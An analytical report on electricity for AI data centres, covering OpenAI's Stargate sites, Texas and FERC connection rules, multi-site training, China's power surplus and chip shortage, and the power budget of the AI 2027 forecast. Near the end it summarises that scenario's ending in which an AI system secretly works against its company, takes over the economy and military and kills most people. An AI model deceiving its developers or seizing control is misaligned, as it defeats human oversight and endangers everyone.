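Most developers who build their own plants still want to join the grid eventually, because it is cheaper and more reliable. If a data centre's generators can run it for a few hours, it can let the utility cut its supply when the grid is under stress. A utility may be able to connect such a customer years before it could promise full power at all times.

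## Abilene: flexible connections and training across several sites

OpenAI's first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, has both a grid connection and its own gas turbines. Stargate is a $500 billion data centre programme that OpenAI runs with the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe built the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe began clearing land in May 2024, and the campus is now at or near full size.

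### What Stargate planned and what it has delivered

Crusoe planned eight buildings that would draw 1.2 GW, including cooling. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gave the operating capacity as 0.6 GW. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was running, a figure that covered only IT power, and Epoch AI halved its own figure to 0.3 GW, according to its *Changelog*. The third and fourth buildings had looked finished in satellite images but were not yet running, so counts that rely on such images can be a month or two early.

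On 10 September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power, or about 0.9 GW in total. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two started up around 1 November, which would bring the site to its full 1.2 GW. It extrapolates that date from how long an earlier building took. Oracle gave no date for them on the September call.

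The later buildings ran two to four months behind schedule. Crusoe's permits listed March 2026 as the completion date for the third and fourth. Epoch AI thinks they started operating in late May, while Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that they were not online in June. Epoch AI also moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November.

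A lack of electricity was probably not the main cause. The on-site power plant looked complete in March, when the third and fourth buildings were still not running, so they were more likely waiting for workers to install and test equipment. Making power on site did cause other problems. During its first winter, the campus went offline for days at a time because of faults in power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites.

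Abilene was also slower than a rival that relied on the grid. Amazon started building its New Carlisle campus in Indiana for Anthropic at about the same time. Cleanview estimates that the campus passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth as much. Crusoe's chief executive puts the cost of his company's data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, compared with a typical $9–11 billion. At $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt, a full gigawatt of turbines adds only about $2 billion, so most of the extra money must have gone on other things, perhaps on building so fast.

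OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but cancelled the expansion in March. Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW instead, so the cancellation did not change how much Crusoe would build.

Epoch AI projects that the seven US Stargate sites will have a combined capacity of over 9 GW by 2029. The capacities below come from its April survey and include cooling.

| Site | Planned capacity | Power source | Latest known progress |
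|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Grid and on-site gas | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | Nothing running in July |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Under construction in September |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mostly on-site | First building due by October |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid | Foundations under way in February |
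| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid | Foundations under way in March |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Grid | Some land cleared in February |

Five of these sites are projected to be finished in the last quarter of 2028, so even a short delay could push a site into 2029. New Mexico is the most likely to be late. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projects late 2028, but the state's Land Office blocked the site's gas pipeline in March 2026, and SemiAnalysis expects completion to slip to 2029. Without New Mexico, the total at the start of 2029 would be a little over 7 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* showed no power online at the Shackelford County site in July, though the developer had promised to hand over the first building by the end of the year.

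Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reported an OpenAI lease in August for more capacity than all seven sites combined. The lease is presumably for the 10.4 GW project in Ohio that accounts for much of AEP's recent growth in contracts.

### Why Texas connects power plants faster

Abilene got its first power quickly, in part because the site already had a substation from 2022 that was large enough for the first two buildings. Texas also approved the permit for a 360 MW gas plant there six days after Crusoe applied. Neither advantage would help a developer who needs a new connection to a crowded grid, but Texas has a rule that helps power plants in that position.

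Most American grid operators make a new power plant wait until the utility has built every upgrade that the plant would need at the busiest hour. Those upgrades can take years, and the grid needs them for only a few hours a year. ERCOT, the Texas operator, by default lets the plant connect before the upgrades are built. If a line is about to overload, ERCOT orders the plant to produce less, and the plant loses those sales. According to Works in Progress, this approach, called "connect and manage", is a large part of why projects get through ERCOT's queue faster than any other queue.

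Other grid operators offer something similar, but developers of 87% of the capacity in their queues choose the slower, firm connection. A plant that may have to shut down at the busiest hour cannot promise to be available then, so it gives up capacity market payments. Texas has no capacity market, so plants there have no such payments to lose. They earn their money by selling electricity, at prices that ERCOT allows to rise very high when supply is short. To copy the Texas rule in full, PJM would have to change how it pays for reliability.

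Connect and manage has probably helped Texas add power plants quickly. Maximum solar output on its grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, and batteries went from almost nothing to 8.6 GW. Falling costs and plenty of sun and land would have produced some of this growth anyway. Even so, ERCOT still forecasts too little power to meet demand in the summer of 2028.

### The rules for data centres

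Connect and manage applies to power plants. Texas offered data centres an equivalent only in June 2026, when its utility commission approved the batch process for studying large users together. Under one option, according to ERCOT (2026), a data centre can connect before the utility has finished the new lines if it lets ERCOT's dispatch software reduce its power use whenever lines in its area are full. Under another, a site with its own generators agrees to limit what it draws from the grid, and ERCOT reserves less transmission capacity for it.

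A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, makes some flexibility compulsory. It imposed disclosure and curtailment duties on users of 75 MW or more, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Curtailment means cutting a customer's supply or ordering it to use less.

Texas is not currently connecting large data centres. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre project in the queue before any more could go ahead (Foley & Lardner, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification*, 2026). ERCOT stopped giving data centres of 75 MW or more permission to switch on. ERCOT (2026) told the commission that 17 large projects, which would eventually draw 6.6 GW, had completed every other step or would do so by the end of the year. ERCOT's audit report is due on 10 December, a week before the commission meets. If the commission lifts the pause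 at that meeting, the projects that were ready in August will have lost about four and a half months.

The pause does not seem to have delayed Abilene much, since Oracle announced the fifth and sixth buildings five weeks after the pause began. The audit should also remove weak projects from the first batch, because ERCOT will disqualify developers who fail verification or do not reply. But in September the commission dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave developers longer to start using power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Ohio's experience suggests that even a small fee would have removed many doubtful requests.

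Federal regulators are pushing other regions towards flexible connections. On 18 June 2026 FERC told six grid operators, not including ERCOT, to justify or revise their rules for customers of 50 MW or more. The six and their members serve nearly two-thirds of American demand. Wilson and Li (2026) report in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* that FERC wants studies that take 60 to 90 days, larger financial commitments as a project advances, and interim service that supplies whatever power is available while the utility builds upgrades. FERC also wants operators to consider studying a data centre together with a new power plant nearby.

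Wilson and Li expect little immediate effect. The legal limits also remain unsettled. FERC encourages flexible service as an option, but in October it rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power first to large customers without new generation.

### How much room flexibility would create

The usual estimate of what flexible data centres could add is from *Rethinking Load Growth*. Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University (2025) calculated that the existing American grid could serve about 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%.

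They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions, which together cover about 95% of the national peak. For each region they treated the highest summer and winter demand as the most the grid could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total went over the limit, the new customers had to cut the excess:

energy cut in an hour = existing demand + new load − seasonal limit (or zero, if the total is within the limit).

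Finally, they increased the new load until these cuts reached 0.25% of its yearly energy. When they allowed cuts of 0.5%, the national total rose to 98 GW, and at 1% it rose to 126 GW.

A 0.25% cut equals switching everything off for 22 hours a year. In practice the cuts would be spread over about 85 hours in the average region, and a data centre would lose about a quarter of its power during those hours. This works because a grid big enough for the hottest afternoon has spare power plants and lines in almost every other hour.

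If American AI capacity kept doubling every year, it would grow by 25 GW in 2027 and 50 GW in 2028, so 76 GW would be enough for two years, roughly the time a new transformer or small turbine takes to arrive. Flexibility could therefore cover much of the time manufacturers need to catch up, but it would not replace new plants for long.

The 76 GW figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because it assumes that electricity can flow freely within each region and that enough plants are available whenever demand is below the old peak. But owners take plants offline for maintenance in spring and autumn because demand is low then. The calculation also leaves out growth in demand from other customers, such as factories and homes with heat pumps, which will use some of the same spare capacity.

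Full local lines are the most serious problem. A region may have gigawatts to spare while the substation next to a data centre has none. A 1 GW campus on a line with room for only 700 MW on most days would lose 30% of its power for much of the year, rather than 25% for 85 hours. Flexibility helps most at sites where the line is full only at the regional peak, and developers will have to find those sites one at a time.

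The cost of idle chips is a weaker objection. By Pandey and colleagues' revenue estimate, losing 0.25% of a year's electricity would cost a 1 GW site $25–30 million, while opening six months earlier would gain it $5–6 billion. Even if the cuts came to 5% of each year's electricity, the gain from opening earlier would cover about ten years of them. Companies may mind the uncertainty more, since they have promised their customers reliable service and cannot be sure how often a utility will use its right to cut their power.

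Small trials have shown that AI computing can respond in this way. In Phoenix in May 2025, software from the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours during high demand. The software slowed or paused jobs that could wait, such as training, and protected urgent ones, according to *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025). A London trial that December, with results published in 2026, cut a cluster's power use by up to 40% in response to simulated requests from the grid.

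These reductions are about as large as the Duke calculation requires on average during the hours when power is cut, but the worst hours require deeper cuts. A site could cover the difference with batteries or backup generators. However, the Phoenix cluster used well under a megawatt, and both trials had a mixture of jobs to choose from. A gigawatt campus devoted to one training run, or to answering users' requests, has less work it can postpone.

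### How large a single site can grow

A flexible connection makes it easier to find power for one more site, but the largest training runs may need more than one site can get. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single AI data centre is doubling every ten months. In September 2026 the record was 946 MW of IT power, at xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. The site has since grown slightly faster than that trend, to 1,246 MW, or about 1.7 GW with cooling and losses.

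At the same pace, the largest site would need 7 GW in the summer of 2028, roughly the maximum output of the largest American power plant, the Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State. The dam could not supply such a site, because the river limits it to about 20 TWh in a typical year, an average of 2.3 GW. A 7 GW site would need several large plants and enough lines to keep running when one failed. The rest of the grid would also have to cope with 7 GW of surplus generation if the site suddenly disconnected.

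The record will probably fall behind its trend before then, because the largest project that Epoch AI lists for 2028 is only about 3 GW. Developers want to build much larger sites, and OpenAI has leased a 10 GW campus, but a campus that size needs more electricity than any American power plant can produce and is very unlikely to be complete this decade.

### Training one model at a dozen sites

A company that cannot get 10 GW in one place could look for smaller amounts in many places. In an October 2025 report for Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov explain how a 10 GW training run could work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The sites would average about 830 MW, less than Abilene's planned capacity.

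The usual way to divide such a run is to give every site a complete copy of the model. In each training step, every site calculates a gradient from a different share of the data. A gradient is a list of small proposed changes, one for each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters). The sites average their gradients and all make the same changes, so the copies stay identical. Only the gradients have to travel between sites. The much heavier traffic among chips that each hold part of one copy stays inside each building.

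A rough calculation shows what this requires. Suppose the model has 20 trillion parameters and each entry in the gradient takes 16 bits. One gradient is then 320 terabits. If a dozen sites form a ring and average their gradients by passing pieces around it, each site sends nearly twice that amount, about 590 terabits per step. The bandwidth needed depends on how long a step lasts:

| Length of a training step | Bandwidth between neighbouring sites | Fibre pairs, at 20 terabits per second each |
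|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 30 terabits per second | 2 |
| 2 seconds | About 300 terabits per second | 15 |

A single long-distance cable can hold hundreds of fibres, so even the faster case is feasible. The speed of light is not much of an obstacle either. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so two trips around a 10,000-kilometre ring take about a tenth of a second.

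The network would also cost little compared with the data centres. At $100,000 per kilometre, 10,000 kilometres of new cable would cost $1 billion, which is 0.3% of the roughly $330 billion that ten gigawatts of data centres would cost at Abilene's price. Even if the optical equipment cost twice as much as the cable, the cable and equipment together would add less than 1%.

Developers can reduce the traffic further by letting each site train separately for many steps before it shares its changes. In *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Douillard and colleagues (2023) used this method to train small language models with 500 times less communication and little loss of quality. These results may not hold for a model with 20 trillion parameters. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks, is easier to spread across sites, because most sites only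 need to generate attempts, send back the results and occasionally receive an updated model.

Sevilla and Troynikov nevertheless expect developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they spread training runs widely. One large site needs one set of permits, one construction crew and one security perimeter, and engineers can change how a model is divided among the site's chips without having to account for distance. In a run that spans a dozen sites, a fault at one can leave the other eleven idle. New fibre routes also have to cross other people's land, although companies can often lease existing cables or lay new ones along roads and railways.

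If a utility uses a flexible connection to cut one site's power by a quarter during a heatwave, that site takes longer to process its share of the data and slows down the whole training run, unless the software quickly moves some of the work elsewhere. But different regions rarely reach peak electricity demand at the same hour, so a company that can move work between sites would lose less computing than if it had put all its chips on one strained grid.

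The size of the largest site therefore does not set a firm upper limit on training. A company with ten or twelve Abilene-sized campuses could train across them at little extra cost if it had to. It would still need 10 GW in total, and every site would need its own grid connection or power plant.

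## China: ample electricity, scarce chips

China could supply 10 GW for AI far more easily than the United States could. In 2025 it added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States did, and its grid has spare capacity. Yet Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI computing. If electricity were the main limit on AI everywhere, China should have the largest share.

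### How much power China has

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2025, all sources | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Solar added in 2025 | 315 GW | 27 GW |
| Wind added in 2025 | 119 GW | Under 6 GW |
| Added in 2026 | About 270 GW by the end of October | 86 GW planned for the full year |

The Chinese figures come from the National Energy Administration. Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity* gives the 2025 total, and pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) gives the solar and wind figures. The 2026 figure is the rise from 3,890 GW at the end of 2025 to 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, as reported in Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). Solar growth has slowed a lot, from 315 GW in all of 2025 to about 130 GW in those ten months.

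The American figures are from the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). They include batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it and made up 15 GW of the 2025 total. In early December, *Energia regenerabilă și stocarea în baterii au adăugat 62,3 GW în SUA* (Neacșu, 2026) put the 2026 additions of renewables and storage at 62.3 GW. Developers had planned about 79 GW.

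A gigawatt of solar capacity supplies much less than a gigawatt of steady power. Solar panels reach full output only around noon on clear days and produce nothing at night, while a data centre runs around the clock. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but produced only 22% of the year's electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt of Chinese wind or solar averaged about 0.16 GW over the year.

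CSIS notes that PJM, a US grid operator, counts 13% of solar's maximum output and 95% of nuclear's toward meeting demand in the busiest hour. If the same percentages applied in China, the 315 GW of new panels would count for about as much in that hour as 43 large reactors.

The wind and solar that China added in 2025 will produce about 70 GW on average, more than the roughly 50 GW that all the world's AI data centres could draw at once. Most of this new power goes to uses other than AI. China used 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, 5% more than the year before, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). That increase, about 490 TWh, is three times what AI-focused data centres used worldwide.

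China also has idle power plants. In *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, says the country's reserve margin has never fallen below 80–100%, compared with about 15% in a typical American region. That figure would exaggerate the spare supply if it counts solar panels at full output. But even without wind and solar, China has about 2,050 GW of capacity and uses an average of 1,180 GW, though the margin is smaller at the busiest hour. The surplus seems to be growing. Yicai reports that in the first ten months of 2026 the average plant produced the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output, 214 fewer than a year earlier. The hours fell partly because solar's share rose and partly because some plants had too few customers.

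### Moving computing to the west

Much of the surplus is far from the coastal cities where most customers live. A government programme called Eastern Data, Western Compute moves energy-intensive computing to western regions, where electricity is cheaper. Local governments there have offered discounts to data centres that use Chinese chips. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, Inner Mongolia has signed around $27 billion of AI computing projects. One is a site of roughly 1 GW for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. Part of the site could open in late 2027 or early 2028.

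The electronics company Huawei already runs a large site in the region. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. The site took almost three years to reach that size after builders began clearing the land in October 2023, while Abilene reached 618 MW in about 28 months. About 76% of the rack space in the surrounding development zone is reportedly occupied. Some empty racks are normal in a zone that is still growing, but chips arriving more slowly than buildings and power would also leave racks empty.

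### China's share of AI computing

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling, while five American companies owned 71%.

The 5% leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts these at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Including them raises China's share to about 7%, or 10% at the top of the range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents based on demand for computing, almost the same as a colleague's separate count of the supply. Even if all of those chips used as much power as Huawei's do at Horinger, they would draw about 8 GW with cooling, less than 1% of China's electricity.

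China's own factories cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output will be equivalent to 23 million. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. It has relied on smuggled memory and on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before American export controls took effect in December 2024. The stockpile should run out this year. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. If Huawei had to rely on it alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

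DeepSeek's planned site illustrates how scarce chips are compared with electricity. China adds 1 GW of generating capacity in about a day. At Horinger's efficiency, a site that draws 1 GW including cooling would hold about 340,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 40% of what Huawei will make in 2026.

### Why China's surplus has not given it the lead

Chips are the binding constraint in China, because another gigawatt of power in Inner Mongolia adds no computing without more chips. Electricity is therefore not the main limit everywhere. This is consistent with CSIS's claim, which is about the United States, where companies can buy the best chips but may lack the power to run them.

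The comparison is less informative because China can't buy whatever chips it wants. American export controls ban selling China Nvidia's best chips or the machines needed to make equally dense ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China has enough electricity to run them. Without the controls, its cheap power might have attracted a much larger share of the world's data centres.

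A commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates that American companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese companies. At that ratio, China would have trailed even with unrestricted access to chips.

Chip counts also don't reflect differences in quality. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese companies still buy Nvidia chips when they can. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia remained the largest supplier in the first half of the year.

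Chinese companies also rent computing from Western cloud companies, so the chips they own understate the computing they use. Some train their models on the outputs of American models, which lets them reach a given level of ability with less computing of their own. The quality of Chinese models therefore understates how much a chip shortage would hold back a developer that has no stronger model to copy.

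### What a less efficient chip costs

Huawei's Horinger data center provides about 480 H100-equivalents of computing per megawatt of IT power, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2 in Memphis, so Huawei's chips need about 2.5 times as much power for the same computing. Horinger also has only 7% of Colossus 2's total computing, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

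The table scales both sites to one million H100-equivalents and takes the Memphis site's cost from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. It assumes that cooling and losses add 40% to IT power, that both sites run at full power all year, and that electricity costs $60 per MWh at each.

| For one million H100-equivalents | Nvidia chips | Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power, including cooling | 1.2 GW | 2.9 GW |
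| Electricity per year | $0.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Cost to build and equip | $32 billion | $79 billion |
| The same, spread over five years | $6.4 billion a year | $15.8 billion a year |
| Total per year | $7.1 billion | $17.3 billion |

The extra 1.7 GW costs about $0.9 billion a year, which would add 13% to the total for the Nvidia site. A Chinese operator could avoid this cost by paying about 40% of the American price for electricity. For example, at $37 per MWh its electricity bill would match that of an American competitor paying $92.50, the middle of the range for US grid power.

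The cost of the chips matters much more. On the table's figures, the Huawei site would cost more than twice as much as the Nvidia one even if its electricity were free. However, the building costs are rough. Epoch AI's figures come to about $38 million per megawatt at both sites, so it probably applied one rate to both, and Huawei's real costs could be quite different. Nvidia also has the advantage when the chips alone are compared. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's newest chip costs about $20,000 and finds that Nvidia's B300, at $40,000, does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some kinds of inference.

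Cheap power can therefore make up for a chip's inefficiency if the chip costs about as much as its rivals for the same computing, but not if it costs two or three times as much. Chinese companies may build anyway, because a developer that cannot legally buy the better chip must choose between Huawei's chips and none. China's surplus electricity is then valuable because it lets operators keep running every inefficient chip they can get.

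### Could power decide the contest by 2030?

Some people expect China's advantage in electricity to matter more as its chip output rises. Fishman told Roytburg that the gap between the Chinese and American power systems will keep growing, because China builds ahead of demand while American investors want their money back in three to five years. The commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in computing after 2030. By then China may be able to make its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the densest chips, and the American power shortage may be worse.

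This worry is reasonable. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. At Colossus 2's efficiency, those chips would need about 120 GW, while the world's AI power capacity would grow by only about 100 GW that year even if it kept doubling. But Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as the generation in Colossus 2. If the true figure is half that, the same amount of computing would need about 44 GW.

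China would also have to produce far more chips. In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese factories start 18 times as many silicon wafers for high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. At Horinger's efficiency, these would need 35–53 GW, which China could probably supply. But Huawei's output would be only 12–18% of Nvidia's two years earlier. It would match the Nvidia chips in use only if a lack of power left more than 80% of Nvidia's production idle. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

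Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). China's ample electricity is therefore very unlikely to give it the lead in AI this decade. It might in the 2030s, if China learns to make advanced chips and the United States still takes many years to connect new power plants.

### American chips in the Gulf

The Gulf states have energy and money, and American companies can take chips there with their government's permission. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a 1 GW Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, and *Gigawatt site inventory* lists MGX, the emirate's investment company, as a partner in the wider Stargate programme. Such projects weaken any limit that the American grid places on AI, because chips that would have sat idle in America for lack of power can run abroad. They also put frontier computing within reach of more governments.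 If an American company operates the chips, the host government does not automatically gain control of the models, but it could cut the site's power or seize the hardware. Gulf companies that own chips could train their own models, subject to American licence conditions that are harder to enforce from a distance. War in the region is another risk. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the growth of AI computing, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

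## AI 2027: a fast takeoff with a power budget

People who write about AI takeover rarely say how much electricity it would use. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is an exception. Five forecasters published the scenario in April 2025, along with a separate estimate of the computing and electricity involved.

The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 its AI systems become better than the best human programmers. By August they surpass humans at every part of AI research, and by December at every kind of mental work. In one ending the company slows down and humans stay in control. In the other, the company keeps using a system that is secretly working against it. AI takes over running the economy and the military, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for such AI to arrive, but their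 median dates were somewhat later.

### How the forecast reaches 62 GW

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) starts from how much chip factories can make. He expects shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the process that joins processors to their memory, to limit growth. He thinks manufacturers will double their capacity for both each year but lose some of the gain because newer chips are harder to make. He therefore expects chip output, measured by area, to grow by a factor of about 1.65 a year. Computing per unit of area also grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, so total computing grows by a factor of about 2.25 a year.

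He then estimates that an H100 needs 1,000 watts, including its share of the data centre's other equipment. The Rubin chip that he expects Nvidia to sell widely in 2027 would need 3,300 watts but would do the work of six H100s, which comes to 550 watts per H100-equivalent.

| Year | New H100-equivalents | Watts for each new one | Total in use at year end | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11 million | 750 | 18 million | 15 GW |
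| 2026 | 25 million | 700 | 40 million | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 60 million | 550 | 100 million | 62 GW |

The new chips of 2027 need 33 GW, which raises Dean's total from 29 GW in 2026 to 62 GW. (Adding each year's new chips to the previous total slightly exceeds his figures for earlier years, presumably because he retires chips after about four years.) He places about 50 GW of the 2027 total in the United States and gives the leading company 10 GW. The scenario itself gives 38 GW for the end of 2026, which does not quite match Dean's 29 GW.

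Dean calculates how much power AI would use but never treats power as a limit. He considers whether factories can make enough wafers, packaging and memory, but not whether utilities can connect the finished chips. His only check on electricity supply is an estimate that AI would use around 3.5% of American generating capacity, which he expects to grow from 1,280 to 1,350 GW.

That comparison understates the task. Much of that capacity runs only part of the time, so data centres drawing 50 GW around the clock would use about 10% of the electricity the country generates. Dean's worldwide total for 2024 was 9 GW, so American AI would need at least 41 GW more by the end of 2027, almost 60% of the capacity he expects the country to add.

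The scenario is more specific about China, where the government builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear plant. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing, and 70% of that is at Tianwan by December 2027. At Dean's average wattage per chip, the site would need about 5 GW, and Tianwan's reactors can produce a little over 6 GW. That would in theory be enough if the plant's current customers got their electricity elsewhere, but not if the site depended on less efficient chips like Huawei's.

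### Twice the power for about the same computing

Epoch AI estimated that AI power capacity was 30 GW at the end of 2025, twice Dean's figure of 15 GW. The two figures measure nearly the same thing, since both cover the whole world, include cooling and other equipment, and assume every chip runs at full power.

Dean was close on the number of chips. His figure was 18 million H100-equivalents, and manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But he underestimated how much power they would use. His totals come to about 830 watts per H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI's come to 1,500.

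Most of the difference is overhead, the power used by everything in the data centre other than the chips. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, so Dean's 1,000 watts adds 43% for overhead. Epoch AI adds 150%, based on a data centre with one recent type of Nvidia server. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the chips alone at more than 10 GW, which would leave less than 5 GW of Dean's total for servers, networking and cooling.

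The true gap may be smaller than a factor of two. If chips take three months to install, only about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. With Epoch AI's lower multiplier of roughly two, they would have needed about 19 GW. Actual capacity was therefore between 1.3 and 2 times the forecast. The Uptime Institute projected only 5 GW for the same date, but that figure can't be used to check Dean's because it estimates the power that generative AI's computing equipment actually draws.

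The same error appears in the figures for a single company. The notes to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* give OpenBrain 2.5 million H100-equivalents and 2 GW of power in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI ended that year with 1.9 GW but only about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

Other forecasters also expected rapid growth. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gave about 21 GW for 2025, closer to the truth than Dean's figure. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reported a RAND forecast of 68 GW for 2027. EPRI was more cautious and thought in August 2025 that American AI could pass 50 GW by 2030 (Huq, 2025), three years later than Dean forecast.

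AI 2027 includes no grid limits, and so far a lack of power has not proved it wrong. Chips needed more power than Dean allowed for, and companies found it. This is good evidence that the grid did not hold back total computing in 2025, though companies met some of the need with spare grid capacity and rented turbines, which they can use only once.

The world now has roughly 50 GW of AI capacity, well above Dean's figure of 29 GW for the end of 2026. If capacity keeps doubling every year, it will pass 62 GW early in 2027. The scenario's 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 77 GW at the end of 2027, assuming computing per watt improves by 40% a year across all chips in use. Goldman Sachs expects the power demand of all American data centres to rise from 41 GW in 2026 to 66 GW in 2027. That 25 GW increase is about what American AI would need to add to reach 50 GW on Dean's schedule.

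The leading company's share also looks plausible. Forecasters cited by Epoch AI expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026, close to OpenBrain's 6 GW, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Friedman misread the scenario when he objected that OpenBrain would need 70 GW for 100 million H100-equivalents. As a reader pointed out, 100 million H100-equivalents is roughly the whole world's computing, and OpenBrain has less than a fifth of it.

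The authors have since moved their dates back because AI progress was slower than they predicted, not because of electricity. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while computing grew mostly on schedule. AI was speeding up AI research less than the authors had expected. At 65% of the pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect computing and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They later raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

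A later takeoff depends more on the grid. Companies have already ordered most of the equipment for 2027, but a takeoff in 2029 would need two more years of growth that nobody has yet secured.

### A million copies on 0.6 GW

Dean expects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use 6% of its computing to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. If power is divided in the same proportion, the copies use 6% of the company's 10 GW, or 0.6 GW, which half of the Abilene campus could provide. That is 600 watts per copy. Since each copy does the thinking of 50 people, each human-speed thinker uses 12 watts, a little less than a human brain.

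The weak point is the assumption that power use is proportional to computing. Dean's 6% is a share of arithmetic speed, but fast inference depends more on how quickly a chip can move data to and from memory. He assumes the copies run on specialized chips with twice an H100's ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed, but he gives no wattage for them. If those chips need twice as much power per unit of computing, the total would be 1.2 GW, or 24 watts per thinker.

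The number of copies is uncertain too. Dean's detailed table lists 600,000 copies running at a slightly lower speed, which nearly doubles the power per thinker. He also assumes that algorithmic progress during 2027 shrinks the model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while making it far more capable. Without that progress, each thinker would need several times as much power.

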